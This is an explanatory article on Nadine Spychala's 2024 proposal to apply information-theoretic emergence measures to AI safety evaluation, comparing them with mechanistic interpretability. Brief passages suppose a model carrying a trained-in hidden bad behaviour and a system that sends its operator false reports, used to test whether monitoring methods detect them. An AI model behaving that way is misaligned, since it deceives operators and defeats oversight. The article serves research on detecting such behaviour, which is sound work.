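# Nadine Spychala's emergence approach to AI safety, compared with interpretability and natural abstractions research

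## What Spychala proposed and what is on record

In 2024 Nadine Spychala, a complexity researcher at the University of Sussex, proposed using mathematical measures of emergence in AI safety evaluations, asking whether they could help detect dangerous behaviour. In complex systems research, emergence means that a whole has properties its parts lack, such as the moving shape of a flock of starlings. Several research groups have written formulas meant to detect and measure emergence, often for studying the brain.

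Spychala presented the project, "Exploring the potential of formal approaches to emergence for AI safety", online on 12 September 2024 at the PIBBSS symposium for that year's research fellows. The half-hour slot included questions. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a research initiative that brings in people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics and pairs each with an AI safety mentor for about three months. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but kept the old name for the fellowship. PIBBSS reports more than 73 alumni since 2022 and has scheduled its first winter cohort for Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027.

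Very little of the project exists in writing. In a retrospective on the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS listed Spychala as a part-time fellow and described the work in one sentence as a "preliminary investigation of applying information theoretic measures of emergence to AI safety evaluation". It also named emergence measures among the year's theoretical strengths, but gave no result. Several other fellows' entries link to a paper or a post, while Spychala's links only to a recording of the talk. On a personal web page, Spychala describes the fellowship only as a use of expertise in complexity science and emergence research for AI safety. The written argument is therefore known only from its title and these summaries. They don't show which measures Spychala favoured, whether Spychala tried them on any network, or what limits Spychala saw. Anyone who wants a fuller version has to reconstruct it from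 Spychala's earlier work and the measures themselves.

### Spychala's earlier work

That earlier work is mostly about whether the measures can be trusted. In a biography for the Software Sustainability Institute, a British body that promotes better research software, Spychala describes doctoral research at Sussex that validates measures of complexity and emergence in "canonical models of complex dynamical systems", meaning well-studied simulations. In a simulation, unlike in a recording from a living brain, researchers know from the equations which parts influence which, so they can check that a measure rises when the parts start to act together and falls when they stop.

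The field needed this sort of checking. In *Measuring integrated information*, Martinez Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared six candidate versions of integrated information (Φ), a family of measures of how much a whole system specifies about its states beyond what its parts specify separately. They observed that little was known about how the candidates compared, especially on non-trivial networks. Without knowing how each formula behaves, researchers can't tell whether a surprising number reflects the system or a quirk of the formula.

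Spychala's other contribution is a Python library for comparing measures. Spychala (2022) explained in a post for Open Life Science, a mentoring programme for open research, that some measures existed only in commercial programming languages and that there was no common setting for testing different ones "under the same constraints". Spychala planned for a single line of code to apply one or more measures to any number of datasets and store the results with the settings that produced them. The first measure was written in MATLAB, a commercial language. Getting it to run from Python took Spychala about three months of the programme, and it was the only measure in the library when the programme ended.

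### Macro-variables, coarse-graining and mutual information

The measures rest on a few ideas that motorway traffic can illustrate. A complete description of a road with four hundred cars lists the position and speed of every car, eight hundred numbers that change by the second. Someone listening to a traffic report only wants to know whether the road is flowing or jammed, and can tell from the average speed. Average speed is a macro-variable, a quantity computed from many small parts of a system, as temperature is from molecules. The rule "if the average is below 30 kilometres an hour, call the road jammed, otherwise call it flowing" is a coarse-graining, because it groups an enormous number of detailed arrangements of cars into two states.

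A traffic jam is also a fair example of emergence. It can move backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards, so someone who studied one car at a time would never see the backward movement.

Mutual information puts a number on how much such a description is worth. It is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. For two variables X and Y the formula is

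I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values. p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each value regardless of the other. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the road is jammed half the time and that, whether jammed or clear, it has a 90% chance of being in the same state five minutes later. The formula gives about 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of one. A single car is also slow half the time, but drivers slow down for exits and lorries as well as for jams, so the car's speed matches the road's state five minutes later only 70% of the time. That gives about 0.12 bits, so the road's current state is more than four times as informative about the road's future as the car's speed is.

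Some coarse-grainings are useless for prediction. Whether the number of red cars is odd or even, for example, is a well-defined macro-variable, but it does not help predict traffic. Even a well-chosen macro-variable cannot contain more information about the road's future than the full list of cars, because it is computed from that list. Any claim that the large-scale description does better than the detailed one must therefore rely on a narrower comparison. Researchers have chosen different comparisons, which is why effective information, Ψ and Φ are separate measures. Ψ, for instance, compares the information a macro-variable carries about its own future with the sum of the information each part alone carries about that future.

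### What the measures might do for safety

A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, while the road had a few hundred cars. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that deep learning inherently involves emergence because a network's internal properties are hard to predict from its individual parameters. The explainer distinguishes this sense of the word from a newer one used in discussions of language models, where an "emergent" ability is usually one that large models have and smaller ones lack. A measure of emergence in Spychala's field compares levels of description within one system, and it could be high or low in a model of any size.

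The hope is that a few large-scale variables could summarise a network's behaviour, as average speed summarises the traffic on a road. A year after Spychala's talk, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) described emergent properties in similar terms, as ones that can be captured by replacing high-dimensional mechanisms with "lower-dimensional effective variables and theories". Someone evaluating a model might then be able to watch a handful of variables instead of millions of activations, the numbers that a network's units pass to one another as it runs. These variables could also give earlier warning of behaviour that belongs to the network as a whole, as carrying out a plan over many steps might, because they could shift while no single unit looked unusual. PIBBSS wrote only of "AI safety evaluation", so both uses are inferences from what the measures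 compute, and Spychala may have had others in mind. Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, explains behaviour by the internal features and circuits that cause it.

The weak point of the emergence measure is that a macro-variable can score well on information about its own future and have nothing to do with deception, sabotage or whatever else the evaluator is looking for. For example, the number of words a language model has produced so far in its answer perfectly predicts its own next value, but is irrelevant to safety. The measure can at best narrow the search, and someone still has to link the variable to the behaviour, either with examples of the model misbehaving or by changing the variable and watching what the model then does.

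Complexity science also has no settled method for a newcomer to borrow. The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico is the best-known centre for such research. In the overview of its *2025 Complexity Science Symposium*, the organisers call coarse-graining and effective theory central to the field, but acknowledge that since the 1990s researchers have made little progress and reached little agreement on how to use the idea of emergence in practice.

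### Habryka's objection and a proposed test

Some people in AI safety think the whole direction is a mistake. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field debates, argued this in a written dialogue with Nora Ammann, published on 2 December 2023 as Ammann's *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI* introduced Ammann as co-founder and director of PIBBSS. Habryka started from the assumption that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap".

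Part of this came from experience. Habryka had several times put long effort into understanding work from the Santa Fe Institute and its circle, and had concluded that the researchers weren't really saying anything. Habryka also argued that groups need a shared language and a shared method to make intellectual progress, so that an experiment can settle one kind of dispute and a proof another, and the conversation can move on. Much interdisciplinary work, in Habryka's view, starts without either. Habryka also thought that general ability matters more than expertise, and that PIBBSS valued intellectual diversity too highly. In support, Habryka said that researchers fairly often win Nobel prizes in two fields, but almost nobody has.

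Ammann would not defend complex-systems research as a field and conceded that some work under that label was hollow. But Ammann said the better work shared a method inherited from physics, network science and the study of dynamical systems. The field was unusual in being defined by those methods and in applying them across subjects. Ammann also thought the approach was better for studying how a system and its surroundings shape each other. A researcher who holds the environment fixed to study a system's internal workings can wrongly conclude that everything important happens inside the system.

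Habryka's impatience has precedents on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, complained in 2007 that after someone answers a question with "emergence", "the phenomenon is still a mystery". The later essay *Emergence Spirals* quotes this line and disputes it. Garrett Baker's *On Complexity Science* (2024) describes a "long and confused love-hate relationship" with the field. As far as Baker could tell, the definition in the field's main textbook fitted any dynamical system. One reader of the post found the field's questions interesting but its answers empty, while another agreed that its methods were shallow but thought they were often useful.

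The objection applies only partly to Spychala's project. Mutual information has an exact definition, and two people who compute it on the same data with the same settings will get the same number, so the measures are hard to dismiss as meaningless. But when two measures of emergence give conflicting results for the same network, it is not obvious what experiment or proof would settle the conflict, and Habryka found that kind of shared method missing.

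A comment under the dialogue addresses this problem and appears to be Spychala's. It was posted by nadinespy, the GitHub handle that the Software Sustainability Institute lists for Spychala, and it raises the same concerns as the 2022 library post. The writer grants that some definitions of complex systems are frustratingly vague, and would like to see explicit comparison on a large scale. This would mean taking one problem that several methods can address, implementing all of them in the same computational environment, and comparing their answers, ideally with a clear idea beforehand of what makes one answer better than another. The writer adds that this would be quite a task for research software engineers, which is the job Spychala held at King's College London. Another participant replied that questions of AI risk would be a good place to try it.

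Researchers could test whether an emergence measure improves on other methods of safety evaluation by training a hidden bad behaviour into some copies of a network and leaving others clean. They could then run the emergence measure, an interpretability tool and an ordinary behavioural test on every copy, and count how many bad copies each method caught and how many clean ones it wrongly flagged. Good results for the emergence measure would be a more effective reply to Habryka than any defence of complexity science as a field. Neither PIBBSS nor Spychala mentions a trial of this kind in the written summaries of the 2024 project, and the software for it is at an early stage. The 2025 version of Spychala's library, now named ComplexPy, still offered only one measure of emergence, computed in two ways, and still needed MATLAB to run.

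## How emergence measures score a macro-level description

Anyone running such a trial would first have to choose a measure. The main candidates are effective information, Ψ and Φ, and they give conflicting results even for a two-bit system.

### Effective information

To compute effective information (EI), a researcher puts a system into each of its possible states equally often, lets it run for one step, and takes the mutual information between the starting state and the next state. EI counts as a measure of causation because the researcher chose the starting state, so no outside influence can have produced both states. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi calculated EI for simple systems at several scales in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). They found that EI can be highest at a large scale even though the small-scale mechanisms completely determine the large-scale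 ones, and they called this causal emergence.

Take a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it jumps at random to one of those same three, with a chance of one in three for each. State 4 stays put. If the researcher starts the system in each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so the uncertainty about it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing that the system started in state 4 removes all of that uncertainty. Knowing that it started in one of the others leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average left over is 3/4 × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, and EI is the difference:

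EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Suppose we now group states 1 to 3 into a single state A and rename state 4 as B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the system starts in A half the time and in B half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about its next state, and knowing the present state removes all of it. EI is therefore 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than for the ungrouped system.

A second way of writing EI shows where the gain comes from:

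EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Here n is the number of states. Determinism and degeneracy both run from 0 to 1. Determinism is higher the more precisely the present state determines the next one, and degeneracy is higher the more the states lead to the same few successors. Degeneracy is zero in this example at both scales. Grouping raises determinism from 0.41 to 1, because it hides the random jumping, while log₂ n falls from 2 to 1. The gain in determinism outweighs the loss of detail, so EI rises. A poor grouping lowers it. Putting 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 leaves an EI of only 0.08 bits.

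### The objection to equal odds

The grouped description scored a full bit because its test used different starting odds. The detailed test started the system in states 1 to 3 three quarters of the time, but the grouped test started it in A only half the time. If the researcher keeps the original odds of 3/4 and 1/4, the uncertainty about the next grouped state is 0.81 bits. Knowing the present state removes all of that uncertainty, so the grouped description also scores 0.81 bits and the gain disappears.

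The same thing happens in any system, since a macro-variable cannot carry more information than the details it is computed from. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reconciling emergences* that, by this rule, the data processing inequality, grouping cannot increase ordinary mutual information. Hoel's theory finds gains only because it resets the odds to equal at each scale. They also object that equal odds give weight to transitions that a system may never make.

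The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar complaint in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, arguing that the large-scale odds should follow from the small-scale odds. Erik Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory, but Aaronson stood by the criticism. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) then took it up in a philosophy journal, in *Causal Emergence*. Their abstract attributes the problem partly to a distribution "extraneous to the system under investigation". One of the journal's reviewers agreed that much of the theory depends on the choice of odds, but saw nothing wrong with that choice for someone who wants to know about a mechanism and doesn't care how often each part of it is used.

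Eberhardt and Lee also object to the way Hoel's method averages over grouped states. In the poor grouping above, "put the system into the state 3-or-4" is ambiguous, because the system can leave state 3 but not state 4. Raising someone's total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, since HDL and LDL cholesterol have opposing effects. Averaging over the two states also distorts predictions over more than one step. The grouped odds give a system starting in 1-or-2 a 5/9 chance of being there two steps later, but the true figure is 2/3. Maximising EI would not select this grouping, but the highest-scoring grouping can also merge states that behave somewhat differently.

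### Hoel's reply and the revised theory

*Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) gives the fullest defence of equal odds. They argue against the obvious alternative, weighting each state by how often the system visits it. Under that weighting, a system that has settled permanently into one state would show no causation, because nothing ever varies. Equal odds work like randomisation in an experiment, removing the influence of common causes. They admit that equal odds can also lead to absurd results. If your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it becomes just as much a cause. A third option is to test only states close to the actual one, though someone must then decide how close.

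They tried all three options on a system of 16 states in two groups, which switches from one group to the other at every step. Across a dozen measures of causation, they found cases where the grouped description scored higher under each option. This is good evidence that causal emergence isn't just a result of assuming equal odds. But the data processing inequality still rules out a gain in EI itself when the large-scale odds follow from the small-scale ones.

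Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, concedes that the original theory needed equal odds to detect emergence and that it should not have. Hoel still recommends them. Otherwise, Hoel argues, anyone measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to weight the result by the number of atoms in each. But the revised theory no longer needs them, because it drops the term for the number of states:

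score = determinism + specificity − 1, where specificity = 1 − degeneracy

When all states are equally likely, the score is effective information (EI) divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. Under this assumption, grouping the states in the four-state example raises the score from 0.41 to 1. If the two groups instead keep their original odds of 3/4 and 1/4, the score still rises, but only to 0.81.

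However, both descriptions still carry 0.81 bits when the odds match, and the score rises only because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. Hoel offers another version of the score that does not divide by the maximum. It adds sufficiency and necessity, then again subtracts 1. Sufficiency is the probability that a cause produces its effect, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. By that formula, the example goes from 0.33 to 1 whichever odds the researcher uses. But a coarse outcome is easier to predict correctly than a detailed one.

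Hoel can answer that coarseness alone doesn't raise the score, since many groupings of states leave it unchanged or lower it. If every state already leads with certainty to its own unique successor, there is no uncertainty for a grouping to remove. This seems right, and it means the revised score reflects something real about a system. But it doesn't settle whether a description is a stronger cause because it predicts more reliably in less detail. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, had already questioned how far the original theory was about causes or emergence.

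The revised theory also partly answers the complaint about averaging, because Hoel now discards groupings whose behaviour over time is inconsistent with the detailed system. Hoel also no longer selects a single best scale, but merges states step by step, records the gain at each step, and calls the spread of those gains "emergent complexity". In two similar eight-state systems, emergent complexity was 2.56 bits for the one with extra structure at intermediate scales and 1.67 bits for the one whose gains came mostly at the last step.

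### Synergy, redundancy and Ψ

Rosas and colleagues compare a macro-variable with each of the system's parts individually. This avoids the limit set by the data processing inequality, because a variable computed from the whole system can easily carry more information than any single part.

Redundancy is information that each of several parts carries on its own, and synergy is information available only from several parts together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with eyesight. You can see an object's colour with either eye alone, so that information is redundant. Seeing stereoscopic depth requires both eyes, so that information is synergistic. Rosas and colleagues proved that a system can have an emergent macro-variable, by their definition, only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future.

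Their practical test is Ψ. For a macro-variable V and parts Xⱼ, the formula is:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V later)

Suppose a system of two bits preserves only its parity, meaning whether the bits match. From 00 or 11 it goes to 00 or 11 with equal chance, and from 01 or 10 it goes to 01 or 10 with equal chance. V is the parity, and all four starting states are equally likely. The current parity predicts the later parity perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Either bit alone gives no information about the later parity, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or differ. So Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues liken such a feature to a "statistical ghost", because it persists through time although no single part influences it or is influenced by it.

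EI shows no gain for the same system, although Ψ indicates the clearest possible emergence. In the detailed description, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the present state removes one of them, so EI is 1 bit. Grouped by parity, the system has two states that each lead to themselves, and EI is again 1 bit. Grouping doubles determinism but halves log₂ n, so the two changes cancel.

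Hoel's revised score agrees with Ψ here, rising from 0.5 to 1. Hoel uses an eight-state system of the same type to argue that EI underestimates emergence. But the agreement depends on what counts as a part. Suppose the first of two bits never changes and the second is a new coin toss at every step. This system has the same diagram of states and arrows as the parity system, with different labels, so EI and the revised score are unchanged. Ψ for the first bit, however, is now 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, because that bit alone predicts its own next value.

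In their 2022 review, Mediano and colleagues treat this dependence on the parts as a strength, because a theory about wholes and parts should give different results when the parts change. But a researcher applying Ψ to a neural network must first decide whether the parts are single units, groups of units or something else, and each choice might give a different result.

### Whole-minus-sum Φ

The simplest version of integrated information (Φ) leaves out the macro-variable altogether. It takes the information the whole system carries about its own next state and subtracts what each part carries about its own next state:

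Φ = I(X now; X next) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; Xⱼ next)

In the parity system the whole carries 1 bit and neither part carries anything, so Φ is also 1 bit.

A positive Φ can come from ordinary transmission between parts, with no synergy. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) compares the parity system with two others that also have a Φ of exactly 1. In one, the second bit copies the first bit's previous value and everything else is a coin toss, so the system only transmits information from one bit to the other. In the other, the parity of the two bits determines only the first bit's next value. The earlier comparison found that six versions of Φ behave inconsistently, and this paper traces the differences to the mixture of effects that each version adds together.

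### Why a low score doesn't rule emergence out

Ψ above zero is sufficient but not necessary for emergence in Rosas and colleagues' sense. The formula subtracts each part separately, so it repeatedly subtracts anything the parts share.

For example, suppose each part of the parity system has an extra bit that is the same in both parts and never changes, and V contains both the parity and this shared bit. V now carries 2 bits about its own future. Each part alone carries one of those bits, the shared one, so the formula subtracts 1 twice and Ψ is 0, even though the parity is still synergistic. In a three-part version of the system, Ψ would be −1. A researcher who had chosen parity alone as the macro-variable would still get a Ψ of 1.

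Rosas and colleagues encountered the problem in a simulated flock of ten birds, using the flock's centre as the macro-variable. Ψ was positive when the birds moderately avoided their neighbours. When they didn't avoid them at all, they circled in an orderly way and the flock's centre was highly predictable, but each bird carried so much of the same information that Ψ became negative. Rosas and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

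Whole-minus-sum Φ has the same defect, and Mediano and colleagues (the 2025 paper) propose a repair that adds the redundant part back once. In the two-part system with the shared bit, this raises Φ from 0 to 1. In a simulation of activity across the whole human brain, the original Φ became sharply negative at the setting that best matches people who are awake, while the repaired version peaked there. The repair requires choosing a formula for redundancy, and researchers have proposed several.

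### Observed statistics and causes

EI is calculated from interventions, whereas Ψ is usually calculated from records of a system running undisturbed, so a positive Ψ does not by itself show causation. Suppose a hidden controller sets two lamps at every tick so that they behave exactly like the parity system, but the lamps themselves affect nothing. Ψ is still 1 bit, even though flipping one lamp by hand would not change the parity at the next tick.

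Rosas and colleagues note that their formulas need only the joint probabilities of present and future states, which can come from observation or experiment. With observational data, "causal emergence" means that the macro-variable helps with prediction. It can also be read causally if the data come from suitable interventions or if the researcher has measured every relevant variable.

Hoel, in turn, objects that mutual information depends on how varied the starting states are. In a ring of components that each copy their neighbour, the mutual information is zero if all of them always start at 0, even though each component still fully controls the next.

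Both complaints matter for safety. A model may contain a mechanism for harmful behaviour that ordinary inputs almost never trigger, and Ψ computed from the model's ordinary activity would give that mechanism almost no weight. EI computed with every internal state treated as equally likely would include the mechanism, but also vast numbers of states the model never enters. An evaluator would probably do better with something like Comolatti and Hoel's local option, which tests small departures from states the model reaches.

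### Choosing the macro-variable

EI can be used to find a macro-variable by trying every grouping of states and keeping the one with the highest EI. Four states allow 15 groupings and eight allow 4,140, so an exhaustive search is impractical for a large network. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) describes an attempt to find the macro-level description from raw observations instead.

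Researchers have to choose a candidate macro-variable, V, before they can calculate Ψ. Rosas and colleagues tested Ψ on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. As V, they used the types of moving pattern on the board, which enthusiasts had catalogued long before, and got a Ψ of 0.58. They also trained a decoder to predict a macaque's wrist position as it reached for food, using signals from 64 electrodes on its brain. With the decoder's output as V, Ψ was again positive. The motion-capture data used in training tied that output to behaviour, and the positive Ψ showed only that the electrodes carried the information jointly. Researchers can calculate a system's total synergy without choosing a candidate, but this is feasible only for small systems and shows only that some emergent variable exists.

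The highest-scoring description can even leave out the variables an evaluator cares about. Suppose that state 2 of the four-state system is the one in which it sends its operator a false report. State 2 has the same successors as states 1 and 3, with the same probabilities, so the grouping with the highest EI merges all three. This grouping scores a perfect 1 bit, but an operator who relies on it can't tell whether the system is sending a false report.

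## Emergence measures and mechanistic interpretability in large networks

Most of the systems in these examples had between two and sixteen states, and exact calculation stops being practical soon after that. Four units that can each be on or off have 16 joint states, which a researcher could group in 10,480,142,147 ways. With twenty units, far fewer than in a language model, there are over a million joint states, and a table of the probabilities of moving between them would have more than a trillion entries.

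Sorting information into redundant, unique and synergistic pieces becomes impractical even sooner, because any combination of parts can share information or carry it jointly. Two parts give four pieces, three give 18, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, treat the full calculation as infeasible for six or more parts. Shortcuts exist for special cases. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) gives exact formulas for effective information (EI) in linear systems with random noise, but language models are strongly nonlinear.

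### Correcting Ψ for double counting

Ψ is much cheaper, since a system of 1,000 parts needs only 1,001 mutual informations, but it over-subtracts whatever the parts share. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the surplus back in stages. If all n parts share an amount R of information about the macro-variable's future, the first correction adds back the n − 1 surplus copies:

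corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × R

Later stages correct for information shared by smaller groups and require increasing amounts of computation. Sas and colleagues reran the ten-bird simulation that had given an inconclusive result in 2020. The first correction raised Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66 for the flock that circled without avoiding neighbours, and from 0.63 to 0.78 for the flock with moderate avoidance. In films of six schools of ten Japanese sweetfish in a shallow tank, Ψ rose from about zero to 0.98. With the complete correction, the rigid, circling flock unexpectedly scored higher than the livelier one. Sas and colleagues want more simulations before anyone draws a firm conclusion from that result.

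The title refers to large systems, but both tests used systems with ten parts. The correction also loses an advantage of the original, which works with any definition of redundancy. Like the repaired Φ, the corrected version needs a formula for R. Sas and colleagues set R to the smallest amount of information that any single part carries. Riedl and Rosas call this rule standard for normally distributed variables, but say that in general it gives only an upper limit on redundancy.

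Ψ can be misleading because it can be positive even when units never interact. Suppose a thousand units change independently, each with a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, and the macro-variable is their average. If all the variables are normally distributed, the average carries about 1.2 bits of information about its next value. The individual units' information about that value adds up to about 0.58 bits, so Ψ is about 0.6 bits. The correction doubles this to about 1.2 bits because it treats units that carry equal amounts of information as if they carried the same information.

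Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, also found in physical models that Ψ is positive in large systems even without interactions. They conclude that its sign can be informative but that its size doesn't measure how emergent a system is. A positive Ψ in a network with thousands of parts therefore means little unless it is compared with a baseline, such as the same data with the time order shuffled.

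Ten parts is a realistic size for a group of AI agents, and the measures have had some success with such groups. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl in which ten copies of a language model each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. With the group's error as the macro-variable, both Ψ and a pairwise measure of synergy were above zero after correction for bias. Synergy and redundancy together predicted which groups did well, but neither did so alone.

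### Parts and time in a transformer

It is harder to say what the parts are inside a single model. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons that processes the result. Some models have many alternative blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine whether a "part" is a neuron, a head, an expert or a layer.

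It doesn't determine what counts as time either. If time runs over layers, each time step is a real step of the computation. But Ψ and Φ need the same variables at each time step, and layers don't share variables. For example, the fifth head in layer 3 has no special connection with the fifth head in layer 4.

If each token is treated as a time step, every head has a value at every step, but a head's output at one token never feeds directly into the same head at the next. Information only moves up through the layers, and the one route back down is the token the model has just produced. So if the values of two heads in the same layer jointly predict their next values, the heads are mostly responding to the same text, like the two lamps with a hidden controller. Synergy over tokens can describe how a model's activity is related across its parts, but showing what causes what takes a separate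 experiment.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of measurement in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They treated tokens as the time steps and attention heads as the parts in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they treated experts as the parts. Each model answered sixty short prompts, ranging from correcting a sentence to imagining a new holiday, with 100 tokens per answer. At each token, the researchers recorded one number per head, the magnitude of its output vector.

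For every pair of heads, they estimated how much synergy and redundancy the pair carried from one token to the next. They averaged each measure over all the pairs a head belonged to, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. A high result means the head's interactions are mostly synergistic.

In every model family, early and late layers were mostly redundant and middle layers mostly synergistic, for both attention heads and experts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core, after a similar finding in the human brain. They also examined Pythia-1B, a small model with saved copies from many points in training. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the transformer's design alone does not produce it.

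They then switched heads off in order of synergy, most synergistic first. This changed the predicted next tokens more than switching them off in random order. In a second test, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and gave the models MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter and least when they added it to the most redundant quarter.

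The last experiment retrained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with five runs for each choice of half. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave better MATH results than training a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. A g of 5 therefore shows a very consistent gap, though not necessarily a large one. If the typical spread were half a percentage point, the gap would be 2.5 points. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

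These are the best results so far for emergence-style measures in language models, and the interventions provide causal evidence beyond correlation. But the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the tests don't cleanly separate the effect of synergy from that of layer position. Position isn't an obvious explanation, because earlier studies found that middle layers could often be removed with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that those studies used tasks that required little integration of information. Disabling high- and low-synergy heads within the same layer would test the role of synergy more directly.

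The synergy scores can also be positive when there is no synergy in any ordinary sense. The paper gives an older formula for redundancy, while Riedl and Rosas report that it used the smallest-amount rule, but both formulas have this problem. For example, if two unrelated bits never change, each carries 1 bit of information about their joint future, and the pair carries 2. Both formulas count 1 bit as redundant because the individual amounts match, so the remaining bit counts as synergy. Unrelated heads with steady outputs could look synergistic for the same reason.

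For safety, the larger gap is that the length of a head's output measures how strongly the head is acting, but not what information it passes on. A head that passes on "Paris" and one that passes on "London" with equal strength look identical by this measure. A model that lies and one that tells the truth could well have the same synergistic core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also left out the ordinary neuron blocks, which may store much of a model's factual knowledge. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, treats the finding as one about the network's global information structure, in contrast to work on the content of particular representations.

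### What a claim of emergence needs

Krakauer and colleagues set a standard that the core meets only in part. They want "emergence" in language models to mean that the network has formed coarse-grained variables which explain or predict its behaviour, so that weights and activations can be ignored. Good performance isn't enough, even when it improves sharply with scale, as in the often-cited example of three-digit addition, where models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. They point out that a half-written program also fails until someone adds the last line, and nobody calls its sudden success emergent.

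They set a stricter standard for emergence in language models than in physical systems because language models are trained. Water molecules are simple and alike, so the large-scale behaviour of water comes from their interactions. Training adjusts each part of a language model separately, using an enormous amount of human text, so a surprising ability may already have been in the text. Evidence of emergence therefore has to come from inside the network. It could be a compressed representation that the network uses, a new set of basic elements for encoding what it has learned, or a reorganisation that comes with better performance as the network grows.

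Their nearest example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They are hesitant even about this example, because another study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics" and they found only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves.

The synergistic core reorganises during training, and damaging it hurts performance. But it is a region of the network, and nobody can read off a value for it that predicts what the model will do next. Riedl and Rosas instead require synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. A circuit that checks whether two bits match would meet this requirement, even though it has no apparent simpler large-scale description.

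### Features, circuits and swapped states

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues want, usually starting with what a network represents. A single neuron is often a poor place to start because it can respond to unrelated things. In one famous image model, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes as concepts overlaid on one another within a network's activations.

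A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W, D, b and c are numbers that training adjusts to make the following as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another to requests for a capital city.

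The next step is to trace a circuit, the chain of features that leads from an input to an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published a method for this in 2025. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, later tested the method on a case with a known answer. Suppose a model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A trace might run from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature and on to the answer, Austin. To test the trace, a researcher suppresses the Texas feature, turns on one for California, and checks whether the answer changes to Sacramento.

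Causal abstraction makes this kind of test systematic. The researcher writes down a simple model of what the network might be doing and specifies which part of the network holds each of the model's variables. For a network that adds three numbers, the researcher might propose that it adds the first two and stores the sum in a certain group of units. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activity of that group from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, this replaces the stored 3 with a 9, and the network should answer 12 instead of 6. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the simple model describes the network.

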